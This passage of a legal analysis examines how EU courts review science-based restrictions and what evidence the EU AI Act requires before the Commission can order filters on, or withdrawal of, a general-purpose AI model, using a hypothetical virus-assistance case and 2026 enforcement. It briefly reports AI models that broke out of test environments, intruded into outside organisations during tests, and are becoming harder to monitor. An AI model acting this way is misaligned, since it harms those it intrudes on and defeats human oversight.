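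The Commission could make the order less severe by limiting its length and scope. It might delay release of the weights for two months while an independent laboratory ran a trial, but let the developer sell filtered access during that time. If the trial were inconclusive, *Afton* suggests that the Commission could keep the restriction until better tests existed. That would be harsh on a developer with no way to resolve the doubt. It would be fairer for the Commission to justify each extension with an updated account of the evidence and the costs, though neither *Afton* nor *Bayer* requires this.

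A halt to training would be much harder to justify if the evidence consisted mainly of experts' worries about losing control of a future model. A short trial might not settle those worries, so the halt could last indefinitely at a very high cost. It might also fail the suitability limb, because it might reduce the danger very little if a less careful developer outside the EU would soon train a similar model. The Commission would then need evidence about how competitors would respond, as well as about the model. Its case would be stronger if the danger came from that particular training run, for example because the model had already broken out of its test environment. Stopping the run would then remove that danger whatever competitors did.

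## How EU courts review science-based restrictions

A developer that considers an order unjustified can ask the General Court to annul it, but the judges will not decide for themselves whether the model is dangerous. One reason is that they lack scientific expertise. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta told the Court of Justice in her 2025 opinion in *Titanium Dioxide* that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists" (quoted in Kila, 2025). The other reason is that the EU treaties assign the assessment of complex scientific facts to the institutions, so judges who redid an assessment would be exercising the institutions' power.

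Judges instead check how the authority reached its decision. In *Commission of the European Communities v Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Trenker SA* (2001), an interim ruling in the dispute over appetite suppressants, the president of the Court of Justice listed the main checks. Judges ask whether the authority got the facts and the law right, and whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. The authority must also consider every relevant factor, give reasons and hear the company before deciding. The Commission could fail any of these checks in the virus case.

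| What judges check | How the Commission could fail |
|---|---|
| Accurate facts | It relies on tests of a different version of the model |
| Complete facts | It never asks whether the model had seen the test questions during training |
| Evidence capable of supporting the conclusion | It infers from general chemistry exercises that the model helps people make viruses |
| Reasons | It orders filters without explaining why the written exercises matter |
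| The right to be heard | It issues the order before the developer can comment on the results |

Judges examine the science most closely when they ask whether the evidence can support the conclusion. They may find an assessment implausible because its data are unreliable or inconsistent, but they will not say what the right assessment would have been.

### Deference in *Gowan*

In *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010), the Court of Justice deferred to the Commission even though the scientific assessment had mostly favoured the company. Gowan sold fenarimol, a fungicide that some experts suspected of disrupting hormones. The United Kingdom, which assessed it for the EU, recommended approval in 1996, subject to further information. In 2000 the Commission asked for a study of the full life cycle of fish, and the United Kingdom concluded from it that the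 long-term risk to fish was acceptable. A working group of national experts confirmed that conclusion in January 2004.

In October 2004 the Commission informally proposed a ten-year approval. Several member states were still worried about hormone disruption, and in 2005 the Commission told Gowan that it might refuse approval. Gowan offered to give up some uses, but in 2006 the Commission proposed a seven-year approval for fewer uses than Gowan's offer would have kept. The final directive allowed only 18 months and covered tomatoes, melons and a few other crops, but not the vines, apples and pears that had been among Gowan's main markets.

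Gowan challenged the resulting Italian rules in an Italian court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid given that the scientific assessment had found the risk acceptable. The Court upheld the directive. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Court found that the restriction complied with the precautionary principle and with legal certainty.

The Commission had some scientific support. Its committee on plants had advised that reduced fertility in male rats was relevant to people, although it dismissed another effect seen in rats. The directive also required new studies once the OECD had adopted guidelines for testing hormone disruption, the effect that worried the member states, so the assessors had lacked an agreed method for testing it. But the Commission seems to have changed its position mainly because of those governments' views, and the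 Court accepted this. An AI developer therefore could not win just by showing that the Commission had once planned a milder measure.

### The titanium dioxide study

The Commission lost a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys, because of one step in its experts' reasoning. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify the pigment as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred a weaker category, suspected carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in an October 2019 regulation. The classification applied to powders in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less.

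The classification depended on the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling very fine titanium dioxide. Many kinds of dust can harm the lungs if too much builds up for the body to clear, so tumours in badly overloaded lungs would be weak evidence about titanium dioxide itself. The Commission accepted part of this point, noting in the regulation that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear particles, as the General Court recorded in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

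The committee had to check that the rats' lungs were not so overloaded with dust that the study was unreliable. It knew the dust's mass but also needed its volume, which is mass divided by density. In an invented example, 8 milligrams of dust with a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre fill 2 cubic millimetres. At a density of 2 milligrams per cubic millimetre, the same mass fills 4 cubic millimetres, so a lung that did not seem overloaded may be.

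The committee used the density of single particles, but very small particles of titanium dioxide stick together in clumps, which are less dense and take up more room. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and the General Court ruled for them on 23 November 2022. Its press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), explains that the committee's failure to account for the clumping made its finding of an acceptable overload implausible. The Commission made the same manifest error because it had followed the committee on a study that was decisive for the classification.

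The court's second reason was that the law allows this classification only for substances with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, but the danger here came from the size and quantity of the particles.

### How much of the ruling survived the appeal

France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review and misread the law (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*).

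Advocate General Ćapeta largely agreed with them. In her view, the committee had known about the clumping and chosen the standard density anyway, and the General Court had simply preferred a different answer. She accepted that the committee had not clearly explained its choice, but did not think this proved that it had ignored a relevant fact. She suggested that judges could still step in if the choice was "scientifically impossible".

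The Court of Justice agreed with the Advocate General about the General Court's mistake but not about the result. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) explains that the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice still upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account.

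Kila quotes the passages that matter most for later cases. Authorities must be able to show the court that they "actually exercised their discretion", and nothing in the committee's opinion showed that the committee had considered the clumping when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty about the clumps did not excuse the omission. Ćapeta was willing to assume that the experts had considered a problem they knew about, but the Court required evidence of this in the opinion.

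The Court also rejected the argument that no single study can be decisive when experts must weigh all the evidence together. Experts may give one study more weight than the others, and judges may then examine that study closely. The Court did not decide what "intrinsic property" means because the first error was enough to annul the classification.

This does not mean that titanium dioxide is safe to inhale. A new opinion could in principle discuss the clumping, explain why the standard density was still the right one, and reach the same view of the Heinrich study, which would revive the dispute over intrinsic properties. The case concerned a classification law that requires reliable studies, so it does not settle how good a study must be to justify a temporary precaution. But the duty to examine every relevant factor applies to precautionary measures too, as the court had held in *Pfizer*.

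### Whether the courts defer too much

Ferri notes that EU law has not settled the scope of the precautionary principle or how far courts can enforce it. Critics of deference often cite *Gowan*. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* argues that the Court accepted the Commission's reliance on precaution without asking whether the Commission had done its analysis properly, which left it with too much discretion. If judges never examine the analysis, an authority can present a guess as a precaution, and the rule against conjecture has little force.

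In a related criticism of the 2025 judgment, Bailleux argues that the Court of Justice relied on shaky distinctions to avoid a genuine review for manifest error. The Court said that judges may fault experts for ignoring a factor, but not for weighing it wrongly. Yet judges cannot decide that clumping was a relevant factor without taking some view of the science. Bailleux would prefer judges to admit this and annul assessments that defy logic or mainstream science, while staying out of real scientific controversies.

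Others fear that close scrutiny will weaken precaution. In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch calls the 2025 judgment contradictory and expects it to encourage more challenges from industry. That fear is reasonable because precaution applies when the science is incomplete, and a company with enough money can usually find something the experts left out. The Commission made a similar point in *Trenker*, arguing that a demanding standard of proof would stop it from reviewing medicines unless new data appeared. Neither the Commission nor its expert committee runs clinical trials, so they depend on companies for much of the data.

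Kila, a lawyer whose firm advises companies, replies that Ćapeta's approach would have reduced review to a formality, because one can almost never prove that a scientific choice is impossible. That seems right, and it is a good reason for the Court to have asked for an explanation instead.

Leonelli thinks that how EU courts should review a science-based restriction depends on who is suing. When a company complains that a measure is too strict, the manifest error test usually protects the authority. Leonelli considers this appropriate because EU institutions do not have to wait for conclusive evidence before regulating. If someone instead complains that a measure is too weak, Leonelli argues that judges should ask whether the authority respected the precautionary principle, which limits its discretion.

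Challengers who argue that an authority was not cautious enough seldom win. Sweden succeeded against the weedkiller paraquat partly because studies in Guatemala and France had found workers exposed to more than the legal limit. France failed when it challenged looser controls on brain diseases in sheep and goats, although it pointed to continuing uncertainty about whether people could catch them. Leonelli infers that such a challenge can succeed only when the risk and the uncertainty are both very high. Judges let politicians decide whether a smaller uncertain risk is worth running. Environmental groups have the same difficulty. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* reports that PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, failed to overturn the renewed approval of the insecticide cypermethrin because the General Court found no manifest error.

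The rule against conjecture has some force, since the Commission has lost cases over fipronil, appetite suppressants and titanium dioxide. But in the fipronil and titanium dioxide cases, it lost because its file lacked something that a more careful authority could have supplied. Judges mostly enforce the rule by requiring careful work, and they seldom find carefully examined evidence too weak. That helps a well-staffed authority more than it helps a company with good scientific arguments.

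### Asking the court to annul an order

In the virus case, the developer would have two months from receiving the order to bring an action for annulment. The order names the developer, so nobody could object that it does not directly concern the developer, as the court did with part of BASF's claim over fipronil.

Judges look at the data available when the Commission acted, so new experiments showing that the model is harmless would help the developer less than proof that the Commission overlooked something. The easiest way to prove an oversight is to raise the point in comments before the Commission decides. If the developer had written that the model might have seen the test questions during training, and the Commission never answered, the file would clearly show the omission.

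The developer would also want the evaluators' full records, including failed runs and the instructions they gave the model. Statements from independent scientists could help show that the conclusion was implausible, but not if they showed only that experts disagree. If the developer won because of a gap in the Commission's reasoning, the Commission could fill the gap and reissue the order.

### Asking for a suspension in the meantime

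Suing does not stop an order from taking effect, so the developer could also ask the president of the General Court to suspend the order until judgment. The conditions appear in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Commission* (1996), in which Britain asked to suspend the ban on its beef exports. An applicant needs a prima facie case, meaning arguments that deserve serious examination. It must also face serious and irreparable harm, and the balance of interests must favour suspension.

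Suspensions are uncommon. In 1999, the Court of First Instance closed 37 such applications across all areas of law and ordered a suspension three times (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2008).

Pfizer's application that year failed mainly because the company had not shown enough harm. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, the president of the lower court said that the disagreement over precaution needed a more thorough examination than such fast proceedings allowed. Pfizer had to show that the ban on its antibiotic could endanger the company's existence or irreparably damage its market share. It could still sell the product outside the Community, and had not shown that its Belgian factory would close. The ban was also due to be re-examined by the end of 2000.

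The president weighed public health against Pfizer's losses and found it "not impossible" that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people. That is a much lower standard than the rule against conjecture in the court's 2002 judgment. At the interim stage, the Commission may therefore need to show little more than a possible danger. Pfizer appealed, and the president of the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Pfizer Animal Health SA and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (1999).

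Courts rarely treat lost sales as irreparable harm because, as the Court of First Instance explained in the parallel case brought by Alpharma, compensation can normally repair a financial loss. The makers of the appetite suppressants still won suspensions in 2000. In Trenker's case, the president of the lower court accepted that doctors and patients would switch to other products and might never regain confidence in a withdrawn one, and that nobody could measure the resulting loss well enough to compensate it. He also noted that in 1996 the Commission had accepted new product information as sufficient on the same data. The president of the Court of Justice of the European Union set the suspension aside in April 2001, criticising the lower court for failing to analyse the scientific reasons attached to the Commission's decision. The Commission later lost the main case, *Artegodan*, and asked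 for that judgment to be suspended while it appealed. *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003) records that the request failed for lack of urgency.

A court would probably not suspend an order requiring an AI developer to add filters, since the developer could keep selling the model. The developer would have a better argument for suspending an order to withdraw the model, because customers can move to a competitor within days and the model may be obsolete before the court rules. It would need to submit accounts, cancelled contracts and evidence that departing customers do not return. A large company would struggle to show that its survival was at stake, and the Commission could answer that customers might come back for the next model. A start-up with a single product would have a stronger case.

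The developer could not use harm to vaccine researchers to prove urgency, because only its own losses count, but the president could consider that harm when balancing the interests. The president would also ask which decision could be undone. If the order stopped the developer from publishing the model's weights, suspending the order for even a day would permanently defeat its purpose, because people would download copies. If the order required filters on a hosted model, the developer could remove them after winning. The Commission could likewise have the filters restored after a suspension, but it could not take back any instructions the model had given out in the meantime.

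### A disputed capability evaluation

Suppose the Commission orders filters because amateurs using the model beat amateurs using a search engine on two of 20 written exercises. The developer says this was luck. If each exercise has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck alone, and the results are independent, a model that gives no help would still show a benefit on at least two exercises about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95^20 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.26).

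If the evaluators never considered this, the developer's argument closely resembles the one about clumping, because the evaluators left out a factor that determines whether the result is reliable. If they did consider it, they might explain in their report that the gains were very large and that both exercises covered the hardest step in making a virus. The court would then probably accept their conclusion, even if other statisticians would have reached a different one. The judges should not choose a statistical correction themselves and declare the result insignificant, because that would repeat the General Court's mistake over density.

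In many disputes it will be unclear whether the evaluators ignored a factor or gave it too little weight. The developer's lawyers would try to present every disagreement as an omission. The Commission's best protection is to record each choice its evaluators made and why, including how much coaching the amateurs received and which version of the model they used. A second evaluation by another laboratory would also help, because a flaw in one study does less damage when the order does not depend on it alone.

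Whether written exercises predict success in a laboratory is a separate dispute. Judges would probably defer to the Commission on it if the Commission had some data and explained its view, but not if it had no data.

The Commission might also want to keep the test exercises secret, since publishing them could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the answers. But the developer can't comment properly on a test it hasn't seen, and the judges can't check reasons that the Commission doesn't disclose to them. The Commission could let a few of the developer's staff inspect the exercises under strict conditions, and give the court the full report in confidence.

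## Evidence thresholds in the EU AI Act

The standards of proof for pesticides, medicines and GM crops differ mainly because the laws that set them are worded differently. For AI models, the relevant wording is in the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission several powers over developers. The evidence the Commission needs depends on which power it uses.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Some of those powers apply only to models with "systemic risk". Article 3 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through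 products that other companies build on the model.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" allow the Commission to count harm that has not happened, so the developer in the virus case could not defend itself merely by pointing out that its model had hurt nobody. The developer could make a better argument from the word "specific". If a much weaker model gave amateurs the same help, the risk would arguably not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

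*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, a model that qualifies today might not qualify in two years, even though it could still help someone make a virus.

### Compute as a substitute for evidence

Under Article 51 of the Act (European Commission online edition, consolidated 27 July 2026), a model enters the systemic-risk category if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication).

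By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Carey cites an estimate that around 25 models had exceeded the threshold by 2025.

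The number of operations used in training is useful because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can work out the number before training ends. It is not direct evidence that a model can help make a virus. Capability tests need a working model, and people can dispute the results, as they do in the virus case. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it, so the Commission may hear about a model before anyone can test it.

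Compute is a crude measure of systemic risk. Carey objects that a model below the threshold could be dangerous if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a model above it might pose no systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as more efficient algorithms. The developer of a model that crosses the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but crossing it does not take the model off the market.

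### Rebutting the presumption

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. To avoid the classification, the developer must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the developer cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments.

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer has to argue from the model's capabilities. It might show that an inefficient training run produced a model far behind the leading ones on standard tests. Filters would probably not help, because they leave the model's underlying capabilities unchanged. In the virus case, the mixed test results would not rebut the presumption. Even if biology tests found no danger, they would not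 measure the model's ability to assist cyberattacks.

The Commission has to make the case for designating a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of business users. The developer can ask for a reassessment of the designation after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". In *Bayer*, the case about insecticides and bees, the burden of producing something new fell instead on the Commission, which needed new data to restrict an approved product.

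*The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) sees elements of precaution in the compute threshold, although EU digital laws do not formally invoke the precautionary principle. It argues that these laws judge risks mainly against constitutional values such as fundamental rights, partly because harms like bias and misinformation are hard to measure scientifically. That could limit how far judges apply the cases on antibiotics and pesticides to AI. Those cases clearly cover public health, which is the concern in the virus case, but they would be a weaker guide if the Commission restricted a model for distorting public debate.

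### From suspicion to evaluation

The Act does not require the Commission to take the following steps in strict order, but they show how the conditions change.

| Power | Who uses it | Condition in the Act | Use in the virus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category | Experts warn that the model may help amateurs |
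| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | The information is documentation the developer must keep, or is necessary to assess compliance | The developer hands over its test records |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office | Earlier information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk | An independent laboratory tests the model |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | Commission | The evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | The developer adds filters and vets customers |
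| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The developer takes the model off the EU market |

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who support enforcement. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, but Article 90 also requires the panel to describe the facts and give its reasons. A report on the written exercises would probably identify a concrete risk, whereas a general worry that AI might help terrorists would not. The Commission does not have to act on an alert and can open an investigation without one.

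The Commission can request information without suspecting that a model is dangerous. It can ask for the documentation that developers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. The panel can also ask the Commission to make a request, but the AI Office first checks that the request is necessary and proportionate and considers the developer's trade secrets, under a rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025). Cornelißen notes that the Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The possibility of a fine weakens the incentive to prolong uncertainty by withholding test results.

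Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act if the answers to information requests were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model classified as having systemic risk to investigate those risks, and the article sets no minimum level of evidence for doing so. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Bayer* when it held that the Commission could review a pesticide "at any time".

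Evaluators may be independent experts working for the Commission, and they can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission must give reasons for demanding access, so a developer could argue that a particular demand was disproportionate.

### "Serious and substantiated concern"

The Commission can order mitigation under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Such an order is formally a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

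EU courts have not yet interpreted the phrase "serious and substantiated concern". "Concern" suggests that the Commission need not prove that a model is dangerous. "Substantiated" rules out conjecture and probably requires something close to the "solid and convincing evidence" in *Bayer*. "Serious" could describe the severity of the possible harm, the strength of the concern, or both. The Commission's 2000 guidelines on precaution, which Vargas and De Gregorio quote, require only "reasonable grounds for concern", so legislators may have wanted a somewhat higher standard for AI models.

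The concern must also arise from an evaluation under Article 92. A news report, a leaked memo or the developer's own test results may be a good reason to start an evaluation but cannot replace it. In the virus case, the Commission could use tests that existed before the model's release, provided its evaluators examined them and reached their own conclusion.

The mixed results might satisfy this standard if the model helped with the hardest steps in making a virus and evaluators had evidence that success on the exercises carries over to the laboratory. A small advantage on two of 20 exercises, without such evidence, would probably not be enough. A developer that argued nobody had shown the model to be dangerous would be applying a stricter test than the Act's, although, unlike Bayer, it would not have to prove its product safe.

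Article 93 also allows the Commission to order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before ordering particular safeguards such as filters, even if the developer's documentation is poor.

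### The missing condition for withdrawal

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the clause on mitigation. The next clause, which allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, adds no evidentiary condition to the words that introduce both clauses, "where necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article seems to require more evidence for a mitigation measure such as a filter than for removing the model from the market.

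The literal reading has some support in the case law. Bayer lost when it argued that the Commission had used a different power to avoid the stricter conditions of an emergency clause. A court might likewise refuse to read a condition from one clause of Article 93 into another. Legislators may also have wanted the Commission to be able to act when it cannot complete an evaluation, perhaps because the developer refuses access or plans to publish the model's weights within days. In *Pfizer*, the court accepted that authorities may sometimes have to act at very short notice without a full risk assessment.

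Even on this reading, the rule against conjecture would apply to a precautionary withdrawal of a model. The fipronil ruling would require the Commission to consider what users would lose, and the Commission would also have to show that no milder measure would work.

The literal reading would make the condition on mitigation easy to avoid. The Commission could order a developer to offer its model in the EU only with filters, call the order a restriction, and claim that it needed no evaluation. In *Fidenato*, the case about GM maize, the Court of Justice did not let Italy use the precautionary principle to avoid a condition written into the law. A developer could cite that ruling against an order for filters labelled as a restriction. The ruling would help less against a genuine withdrawal, because the clause that covers withdrawals does not contain the condition.

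A second reading is that withdrawal requires at least the same concern as mitigation, since withdrawal is usually the heavier burden. This fits *Bayer*, in which the General Court applied the same standard of proof to amending and withdrawing an approval. But this reading works badly for problems other than danger. For example, if a developer persistently refused to produce any of the required documentation, the Commission could not remove its model without first finding a systemic risk.

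Withdrawal could instead be a last resort for enforcing the other two clauses. The evidence the Commission needs would then depend on why it orders withdrawal. To act on missing documentation, it would have to establish the breach and explain why a fine was not enough. To withdraw a dangerous model, it would need a serious and substantiated concern and good reason to think mitigation would fail. It would not always have to try mitigation first, because in *Bayer* the court accepted that some milder measures were unlikely to work.

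This third reading seems the most convincing, because it gives the condition on mitigation a purpose and still leaves a remedy against developers who ignore their other duties. Its weakness is that the article does not say the clauses depend on one another. Until a court decides, the Commission would be safest completing an evaluation before it withdraws a model on grounds of risk. If the developer prevented the evaluation, the Commission could record the refusal and rely on the literal reading.

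None of the readings requires stronger evidence for withdrawal than for mitigation. *Artegodan* would probably not add such a requirement, because it protected medicines that authorities had already approved.

A developer can gain a little of that protection by offering commitments. If it proposes safeguards against a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 does not require an evaluation for this. In the virus case, the developer could offer to filter dangerous requests and vet customers, and the Commission would get those safeguards without proving a serious concern. If the Commission later demanded more on the same evidence, the developer could argue that it had already accepted the safeguards.

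### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The Act does not define how much systemic risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and civil society. Mätzler reports that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

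Under the safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, each developer should set its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them. Developers normally do this by defining measurable capability levels for each systemic risk. They then compare the model with those levels, leaving a safety margin for test errors and for safeguards that may not work. A developer should continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

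In the virus case, the developer might have decided that the risk becomes unacceptable without filters once the model gives amateurs "meaningful help" with making a virus. The mixed results might fall just short of that level, but because the tests are uncertain, a proper safety margin could still require filters. The Code does not give a number for the margin, so the developer has to decide how wide it should be.

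Letting a developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk resembles a safety case in which the company writes both the standard and the argument. The developer has to explain why it considers its model safe enough, and the Commission can check that explanation. If a developer breaks its own criteria, the Commission has good evidence that the developer failed to manage risk. But a developer with lax criteria could meet them and still release a dangerous model. The Commission does not have to accept those criteria when it evaluates the model itself.

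The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the four required roles, which cover oversight, ownership of each risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. Assigning the roles helps an investigator find out who accepted a risk and what they knew, but not whether they were right to accept it.

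### Whether the Act leaves too much to companies

Carey argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. The definition of systemic risk covers almost any large harm, and the compute threshold identifies models but not what is dangerous about them. The criteria for designating smaller models are unweighted, so a developer can't tell whether a large user base matters more than autonomy. The Act also has no intermediate level between models in the systemic-risk category and those outside it.

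Carey's other main objection is that companies help define the risks they create. They took part in drafting the Code and carry out most of the assessments, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure technically. A draft of the Code partly supports this worry, since it listed risks to fundamental rights only for "potential consideration" while requiring companies to assess other risks.

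In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) similarly criticizes enforcement for letting developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide.

In an open letter, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Even the simple threshold of 10^25 operations depends on developers honestly reporting how much computation they used.

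The usual reply is that rules for a fast-changing technology must be flexible. ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities could have gone out of date just as quickly. A law that fixes one scientific view can also be hard to correct. In an example Carey gives, EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets aimed to protect small fish, but scientists later questioned whether removing the large ones was damaging the stock.

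Flexibility is a good reason for a broad definition when a company must investigate a risk, but a weaker one when it must withdraw its model, because it then needs to know what it did wrong. The Commission can largely solve this problem in individual cases by naming the risk, setting out its evidence and saying what would end the order. EU courts would probably require it to name the risk and set out the evidence anyway.

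The dependence on companies is harder to fix. The AI Office can use an information request to ask a developer when it stopped testing and why, which would reveal some of the choices that concern Martino Lena. But the Office can judge the answers only if its staff could have run the tests themselves.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies.

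The AI Office apparently sent these requests mainly to companies that were not already talking to it informally. On 11 September, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalls, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. His qualification, "in extreme cases and where necessary", suggests that the Commission sees a recall as a last resort, but a remark at a press briefing does not settle what evidence Article 93 requires.

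By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and nobody has reported that its tests were an evaluation under Article 92. If they were not, the results alone, however worrying, could not support a mitigation order.

In October, the AI Office turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from both companies had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If the replies are also insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the models to check compliance.

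Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The effects in the EU matter legally because a mitigation order requires a systemic risk at EU level.

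The companies may argue that the Act does not cover what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

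The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that developers of models with systemic risk cannot rely on an exception for purely internal use. This helps the Commission's case somewhat, but the exception concerns models that a company has built into a working system, not models under test. The Commission would have a stronger case if staff were already using the model in their ordinary work, or if the company had already released it. An incident during research could also be evidence about a released model with similar training, even if the Act did not cover the research itself.

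On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there was no public report of an Article 92 evaluation or an Article 93 order, so the Commission had yet to test what counts as a serious and substantiated concern.

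## Evidence thresholds in United States law

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act, but its courts have disagreed since the 1970s about how much an agency must know before it restricts something that may be harmful. Two appeals courts let the government act on suspected harm. The Supreme Court later required another agency to show a significant risk first. Courts could take either approach to an American AI law, depending on its wording.

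### Lake Superior and leaded petrol

In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), a federal appeals court heard a case about an iron-ore processor that dumped about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. Asbestos-like fibres from the waste had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Scientists knew that workers who inhaled asbestos had higher cancer rates, but not whether people who drank the fibres would too. Researchers who examined tissue from dead residents found no such fibres. The trial judge had nevertheless ordered the company to stop dumping immediately.

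The appeals court said it could not find harm more likely than not. It still found a violation, because the water pollution law covered discharges "endangering" health, and an acceptable but unproved medical theory gave reason for concern. But it gave the company a reasonable time to switch to dumping on land, partly because the harm was uncertain and partly because an immediate closure would have put about 3,000 people out of work.

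*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerned lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. Manufacturers objected that people also absorb lead from food, water and paint, and that nobody had shown that lead from exhausts caused identifiable harm.

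The appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. It held that something can be a danger without being certain to cause harm, and that a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public as much as a larger chance of a lesser one. The court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a law is precautionary and the science is unsettled. The EPA could rely on the combined evidence of several studies that were individually inconclusive. The judges still reviewed those studies to check that the agency's conclusion was rational. In 1977 Congress adopted the more permissive wording "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

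Under an AI law with that wording, the mixed test results in the virus case might well support an order to add filters. The agency would have to explain why success in the written exercises matters, but it would not need an experiment in which amateurs made a virus.

### The *Benzene* case

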